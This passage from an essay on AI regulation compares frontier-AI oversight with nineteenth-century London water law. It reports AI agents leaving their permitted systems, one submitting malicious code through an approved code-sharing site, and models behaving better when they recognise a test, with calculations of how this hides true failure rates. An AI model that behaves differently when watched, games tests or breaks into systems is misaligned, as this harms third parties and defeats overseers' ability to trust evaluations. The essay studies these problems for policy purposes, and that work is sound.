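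The worst incidents are also very rare. Anthropic found four break-ins in its 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. A trial would need roughly 50 incidents in the unprotected group to have a good chance of detecting, at the usual level of statistical significance, that a safeguard had halved the rate. At Anthropic's rate, that would take about six billion transcripts in each group. The true rate is probably higher because the count was a minimum, but the trial would still be enormous.

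Researchers can get an answer much faster by testing situations in which failures are common. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, or 21 per cent. Fewer than 200 runs in each group would usually be enough to detect a safeguard that halved that rate. It is less clear whether the result would carry over to ordinary use.

Comparing two released models is less informative than comparing two copies of the same model. A new model usually differs from the previous one in its training, abilities and safeguards, so nobody can be sure which change made it safer. Three of London's water companies created the same problem in 1855 by changing their water source and their filters at the same time.

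### Tests that a model can recognise

A filter bed worked equally well whether or not an analyst was taking a sample, but an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. The people running the waterworks could respond to testing. The foreman at Old Ford could have kept the sluice shut on sampling days, and the company used its clean results as a defence. AI developers can game tests in similar ways.

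If developers train a model on a test, or on tasks much like it, its score may rise without its behaviour improving elsewhere. A model may also behave differently because something in the task suggests it is a test. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists this among the reasons test results could mislead a regulator. AISI and Anthropic still disagree about how far it explains the better results of newer Claude models.

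A simple calculation shows how much it could matter. Let q be the share of tests that a model recognises, and suppose it behaves perfectly in those and normally in the rest:

measured failure rate = (1 − q) × true failure rate

If a model fails in 10 per cent of real tasks, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and does not fail those, its measured failure rate will be 1 per cent. Bacteria cannot recognise a test, so water results never needed correcting for this. To correct an AI result, testers would need a reliable figure for the share of tests the model recognises, and they do not have one.

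Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it does in use, because it may do things in an exercise that it would avoid in ordinary work. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its real targets were simulated, and Claude's known break-ins all happened in exercises where testers had told it that it was in a simulation.

Sampling real work instead of staging an examination, or building tests from past tasks, can make the problem smaller. Carpenter and Ezell also recommend combining ordinary tests with studies of a model's internal activity and with "red teaming", in which people deliberately try to provoke failures. They compare red teaming to the stress tests that regulators run on banks. Such tests have a known weakness, which is that testers mostly look for failures somebody has already imagined. Regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not include a severe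 enough fall in house prices.

### Time to correct mistakes

In the 64 years between the Act and London's first use of chlorine on Thames water in 1916, the authorities appointed an inspector, adopted bacterial counts and took over the companies. They could make these corrections slowly because the problem hardly changed. Cholera was still the same disease in 1892, and engineers still used Simpson's kind of filter. But the delay did harm, as in the epidemic of 1866.

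AI rules go out of date much faster than water rules. California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations took effect in January 2026, and by December most of that year's Claude models were below it. Some mistakes with AI may also be impossible to correct. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying action against serious and irreversible harm.

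Some writers argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction, partly because of the right to life. The claim is ambitious, since they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute exactly what the principle requires. But their point that extinction is irreversible is a serious objection to using London as a model, because the city could survive an epidemic and learn from it in a way that nobody could after an extinction.

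For less extreme failures, AI developers can often correct mistakes faster than a water company could. Southwark and Vauxhall needed years to build new works. A developer can take just hours to withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, and Chen and colleagues' AI agents tried out each new training method in about half an hour. But if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies.

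Governments might be able to correct AI rules quickly too. Carpenter (2024) suggested in a preliminary draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that such rules could be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which would let governments experiment. There is little evidence for this yet, and older laws on new technology give some reason for doubt. In 1865 Parliament limited steam vehicles on British roads to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. It did not raise the speed limit until 1896, by which time engineers were building much lighter cars.

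### Few suppliers and visible works

Eight companies supplied nearly all of London's piped water, and they could not hide their works or move them abroad. Carpenter and Ezell examine a similar condition for AI in their study of "approval regulation", in which a company must test a product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow it. The American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new medicines this way. The 1852 Act also contained a small approval scheme, which required the companies to get the Board of Trade's consent to use a new source.

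According to Carpenter and Ezell, approval works for medicines because the regulator can tell what the product is, who makes it and whether they have tested it. The regulator also knows many of the likely dangers, such as liver damage, and has established ways to measure them. Companies have a reason to cooperate because they will want approval for their next drug. This system, and the professions and records that support it, took many decades to build.

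Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. A few well-known companies train the leading models, and training takes so much computing power that a regulator might detect it from equipment purchases or electricity use. If training stays this expensive, the number of companies should stay small enough to regulate.

Better methods keep making a given level of ability cheaper to achieve, which could let smaller developers catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that monitoring data centres will become less and less practical as a result. The product is also hard to define, because a customer can retrain an approved model or connect it to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell describe a regulator that makes a well-informed decision about the original model but never sees the altered version. The 1852 Act left a comparable gap because it did not cover wells, which many London households still used.

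Even the FDA finds it hard to make companies do all the testing they promise. For drugs approved in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised five years earlier. Financial regulators have far more staff than anyone who checks AI companies. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while METR's agreement with Anthropic gave six people close access to its internal tools. The comparison is rough because there are thousands of banks, but it suggests how new AI inspection is.

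An inspector also learns less from visiting a data centre than from visiting a waterworks. Bolton could measure a filter bed and work out how fast water passed through it. An inspector in a data centre sees rows of computers, and even a model's developers cannot predict everything it will do by examining its weights. Inspectors can still check how the model is run, including what an agent can connect to, who approved its permissions and whether its monitors were switched on. Bolton's inspections were similar, since he checked how the companies ran their filters and could not test for cholera.

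Having few suppliers makes inspection easier, but it also means one supplier's mistake can affect more people. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if many products use one model, a single weakness could expose them all. Similarly, the East London Company's fault at Old Ford in 1866 affected much of the East End. More independent sources would not have guaranteed safety either, as the contaminated Broad Street well had shown in 1854.

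### One duty written three ways

Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI agents from breaking into computers that their operators have no right to use. It could write the duty in any of these forms.

| Kind of rule | What the law would require | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Source rule | Train agents only on material from which the developer has removed accounts of computer attacks | The training data |
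| Process rule | Run agents only where they can connect to nothing except systems on a list that the operator has approved | The list and the network settings |
| Performance standard | Show that an agent leaves its permitted systems no more than 3 times in 3,000 test tasks | The test results |

A developer could follow the source rule and still produce a dangerous agent. An agent that understands networks and programming may work out an attack without having read about one. Reinforcement learning could reward it for getting past obstacles, including security measures. It might also come across a method while working, as Vaid's agents did when they read their teammates' cheats. The ban on tidal water had a similar weakness, because towns above Teddington still drained into the Thames.

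The process rule would prevent more of the harm, but its value depends on which sites the operator approves. A programming agent usually needs a code-sharing site, so its operator would probably approve one. The agent could then use that site to submit malicious code to somebody else's project, as Mythos 5 did, without connecting to an unapproved site. Operators might also approve more sites whenever a job was urgent, much as the East London Company's staff turned to unfiltered water when demand was high.

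An agent could meet the performance standard by learning the wrong rule. If every forbidden machine in the test had a name beginning with "ext", the agent might learn only to avoid those names, much as the imaginary toy learned to refuse requests containing "help".

A model could also pass by recognising the test. Suppose it leaves its permitted systems in 1 per cent of real tasks. If it behaved the same way in a test of 3,000 tasks, it would commit about 30 violations and almost certainly fail. If it recognised 95 per cent of the test tasks and behaved well in those, it would average 1.5 violations and pass more than nine times out of ten. It would still leave its permitted systems about 10,000 times in a million real tasks.

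A law could combine the three rules, and they would cover some of each other's gaps. If the test missed a fault, the list would still limit what the agent could reach. Unannounced checks of real work could reveal a list that had grown too long or an agent that behaved well only in tests. The code-sharing site would remain a problem, because an agent could follow all three rules and still submit malicious code there.

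To deal with that, the legislature might require a person to approve everything an agent publishes. But a reviewer with 960 submissions to approve in an eight-hour day could comply by spending 30 seconds on each, which is usually too little time to understand the code.
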